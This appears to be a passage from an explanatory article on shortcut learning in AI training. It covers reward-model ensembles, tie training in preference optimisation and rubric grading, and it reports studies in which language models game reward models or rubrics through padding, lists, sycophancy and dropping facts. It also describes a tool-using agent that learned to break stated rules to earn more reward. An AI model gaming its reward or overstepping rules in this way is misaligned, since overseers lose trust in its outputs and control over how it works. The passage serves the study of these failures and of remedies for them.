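Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with other rules. When the shortcut was the first number in the list instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 0, 20 and 23 runs. In another version, the networks had to predict the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. No run generalised when this shortcut was right a third of the time, which is chance and so gives no information about the answer. When it was right 15% of the time, 28 runs generalised,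 and when it was right 50% of the time, 27 did. So the benefit came from any departure from chance, including accuracy below chance, which makes the first number's remainder evidence against that answer.

The advantage of depth was less consistent. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, one-layer, one-head networks generalised in 15 of 30 runs at 50%, more than any two-layer network did at any setting. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

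The experiments used small networks and artificial rules, and the conflict was between two parts of the same dataset under one loss, not between two metrics. They therefore test the proposed mechanism but not a fairness or privacy objective. Chou and Hoang also did not run group DRO or reweighting, so their results can't show that those methods would do worse than leaving the data unbalanced. Balancing the groups helped a great deal on Waterbirds, where the network had already learned useful image features.

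Balanced data seems to be safe when the network can learn the sum without help from the shortcut. In an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised in all ten runs at each of the three levels, including 50%.

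## Do several reward signals stop language models from learning shortcuts?

In most of the experiments so far, the models learned from fixed labels. Chatbots also learn from scores given to their own answers, usually by another model. Dai and Xiao's argument from Goodhart's law applies directly to this kind of training, so a language model trained on several scores should be less able to exploit the flaws in any one of them.

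### How a reward model learns shortcuts

A *reward model* takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). To train one, developers show people pairs of answers and record which they prefer. Developers usually assume that people prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2 points. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss described earlier, with the difference between the two scores as the margin.

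A reward model learns to pick the preferred answer from a pair, so it can learn any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples. If people often choose the longer answer because it is more thorough, length predicts which answer they prefer, and the reward model may also give padded answers a high score.

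Developers use the score in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), training adjusts the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The penalty limits how much the model can change, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

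### Goodhart's law

The harder a system optimises a score, the more likely it is to find the score's errors. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every good answer. With the same reward model, the highest-scoring of 16 random answers has the flaw 15% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 has it 99% of the time.

During RLHF, the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while the quality people see rises and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. To study it cheaply, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton simulated it in 2023 with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the pairs of answers used to train smaller reward models, and its scores later serve as the measure of true quality.

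### Averages, minimums and thresholds

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement between the models. A developer could also require each answer to reach a threshold on every score.

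In this constructed example, three reward models score three answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Off-topic | 2 | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Padded | 3 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 |

Only the first reward model overrates the off-topic answer. Its error is large enough to give that answer a higher mean score than the good answer, but the good answer ranks higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty. Requiring every score to meet a threshold of 4 would also reject the off-topic answer.

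All three reward models score the padded answer too highly, so it ranks first under every rule and passes the threshold. Adding reward models, like adding any second metric, helps only if at least one score penalises the shortcut more than it penalises good answers.

### The ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

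With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, even when n reached 12,500, but using the mean score led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

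Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models are therefore underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

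This variety made ensembles useful. When summarising Reddit posts, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from different runs. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other methods.

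Ensembles of reward models did not completely stop language models from exploiting errors in the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model with RLHF, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the model was rewarded for quality. When it was rewarded for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that says less contains fewer mistakes. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

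The reward models' preference for lists is puzzling, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The format alone did not predict the label, so the models may have learned the preference from pretraining or from something that lists share with good answers.

The two studies probably differ because their errors came from different sources. In the simulation, the gold model defined quality, so if it overrated long answers, long answers counted as good. If the reward models shared that bias, the experiment would not record it as an error.

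Later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models, again in a simulation with a gold model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that average the parameters of several reward models or combine specialised parts within one. The members of these ensembles can still share errors, and sharing most of a network could make that more likely.

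### Training on ties

If all the reward models learn a shortcut from the same preference data, changing the data may work better than adding models. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties to the data, pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways, and choosing each winner at random.

They analyse *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the log of how much more probable training has made it. For a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, and as long as training changes the scores only slightly, the learned weights are

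θ = (2/β)·Σ⁻¹μ.

Here μ is the average difference in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer, and Σ contains the average products of those differences. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of the same data doesn't remove a shortcut.

Suppose people compare pairs of answers and always choose the better one. The better answer's quality is higher by 1 point in half of the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. In each half, the better answer is one paragraph longer in 80% of the pairs and one paragraph shorter in 20%.

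1. The average differences are μ = (2, 0.6) for quality and length. The average squares are 5 and 1, and the average product is 1.2.
2. Leaving out the factor 2/β, the formula gives a weight of 0.36 per point of quality and 0.17 per paragraph. An answer that is 1 point better but three paragraphs shorter would lose, because 0.36 − 0.51 = −0.15.
3. Now add one tie for every ordinary pair, with answers that differ by one paragraph. The weights become 0.38 for quality and 0.07 for length, and the shorter answer wins by 0.17.

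The formula gives length a weight even though people ignored it, because length adds to the margin when the gap in quality is small. If the gap were always the same size, length would get no weight. The result also depends on the approximation, because with much longer training on these pairs, cross-entropy would favour quality alone, as in the max-margin example without private coordinates.

Ties work because, as in the clipping example, confident wrong predictions produce larger gradients than confident right ones. If length gives one of two tied answers a lead of 2 points, a label that disagrees pushes the lead down with a gradient of 0.88, while one that agrees pushes it up with a gradient of 0.12. With random labels, the lead shrinks until it reaches zero. The two answers are equal in quality, so ties don't directly change the weight on quality.

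The effect resembles that of Garg and colleagues' penalty on pairs of comments, but the developer doesn't have to identify the shortcut, as long as some tied answers happen to differ in it. Ties also don't have to conflict with the original goal, since a model that judges only quality already rates tied answers equally.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, but in training it also correlated almost perfectly with irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In "informative" ties, the two hotels differed widely in the irrelevant details.

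| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

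A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, selects the ties on which the model's two scores differ most, because a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. On a version of the hotel task, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. For a second task, the researchers added emojis to real answers, usually more to the safer one. Selection raised accuracy on that task from 59.3% to 68.4%.

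*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses pairs of responses that differ only in style and marks the one the bias disfavors as preferred, so that the average difference in style between preferred and rejected responses cancels out. This requires knowing which style the bias favors, and the paper does not include an experiment comparing these labels with random ones.

The tests of tie training used a small language model and shortcuts the researchers had planted. On real data, someone has to decide which answers are equally good. If annotators overrate long answers, a long answer they rate equal to a short one will tend to be worse, and training on that tie would teach the model the annotators' bias. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes another approach, similar to the penalties on gender or hospital, which trains the reward model to be invariant to features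 such as length and tone.

### Scoring with a rubric

Developers can give a grader model a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, instead of asking it for one overall judgement. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric gives the language model many objectives at once, and people can read them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. During training, either the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded its answers. A panel of three leading models checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

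With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Using a stronger grader did not fix errors in the rubric itself. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it chose the model trained with the strong grader over the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it chose the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

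About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Adding material could therefore raise many scores at once, as padding did with the three reward models in the earlier example. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that they ran each configuration only once. The panel consisted of models, which may have their own biases.

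Adding up the points for each criterion can also let minor points make up for a serious omission. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to go to hospital and 1 point for each of ten pieces of general advice. An answer with all the general advice but no mention of hospital scores 10 out of 15, while one that tells the patient to go to hospital and gives three pieces of advice scores 8.

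*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that after medical training, a model's answers met more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. The paper's remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets all the criteria in a group. This threshold rule recovered a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Making the answers shorter recovered almost none of it, so the problem was not simply length.

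*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria from the rubric at each training step, to make it harder for the model to rely on stock phrases that satisfy the same criteria every time. If the criteria have equal weights and the number removed is fixed, each answer's expected score stays the same. The same answer still scores highest on average, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that meet a criterion's wording but not its meaning, and suggests training on several plausible versions of the rubric.

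### When the reward conflicts with a rule

A reward that accurately measures useful work can still encourage a model to break a rule about how to do it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied this with a 4-billion-parameter model that used software tools to complete tasks. The instructions stated the rules, and the model could always finish a task without breaking them. In the *conflict tasks*, breaking a rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy, while the ordinary tasks allowed the same behaviour.

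Mixing in ordinary tasks slowed how quickly the model learned to break rules but did not prevent it. In one type of task, the model broke a rule for extra reward in 81.3% of test attempts after training only on conflict tasks. After the same amount of training on a mixture with 25% conflict tasks, the rate was 18.8%, but it reached 97.9% when training on that mixture continued to 128 updates. The ordinary tasks added variety but did not reduce the reward for breaking a rule.

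Shen then subtracted a penalty of 1 from the reward whenever the record of an attempt contained a violation. In theory, the best permitted strategy earns more than breaking the rule if the penalty is larger than the extra reward from breaking it. The table shows results from a separate comparison on the same type of task, with 48 attempts per condition.

| Measure | Before training | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
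|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule for extra reward | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without any violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done, under the rule | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Share of possible work done, with wider permission | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Under the rule, the model trained with the penalty did less work than the one trained without it, because it stayed within the limit. When the instructions permitted more, it used most of the extra freedom, so it had not simply learned to do less. The effect also held on 32 new tasks whose requirements changed partway through, where the model with the penalty finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone.

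The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the rules, removing only some of the violations. It also relied on exact checks of each attempt, which were possible because the experimenter had built the tasks. If a developer had to use another model to judge compliance, the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's errors.
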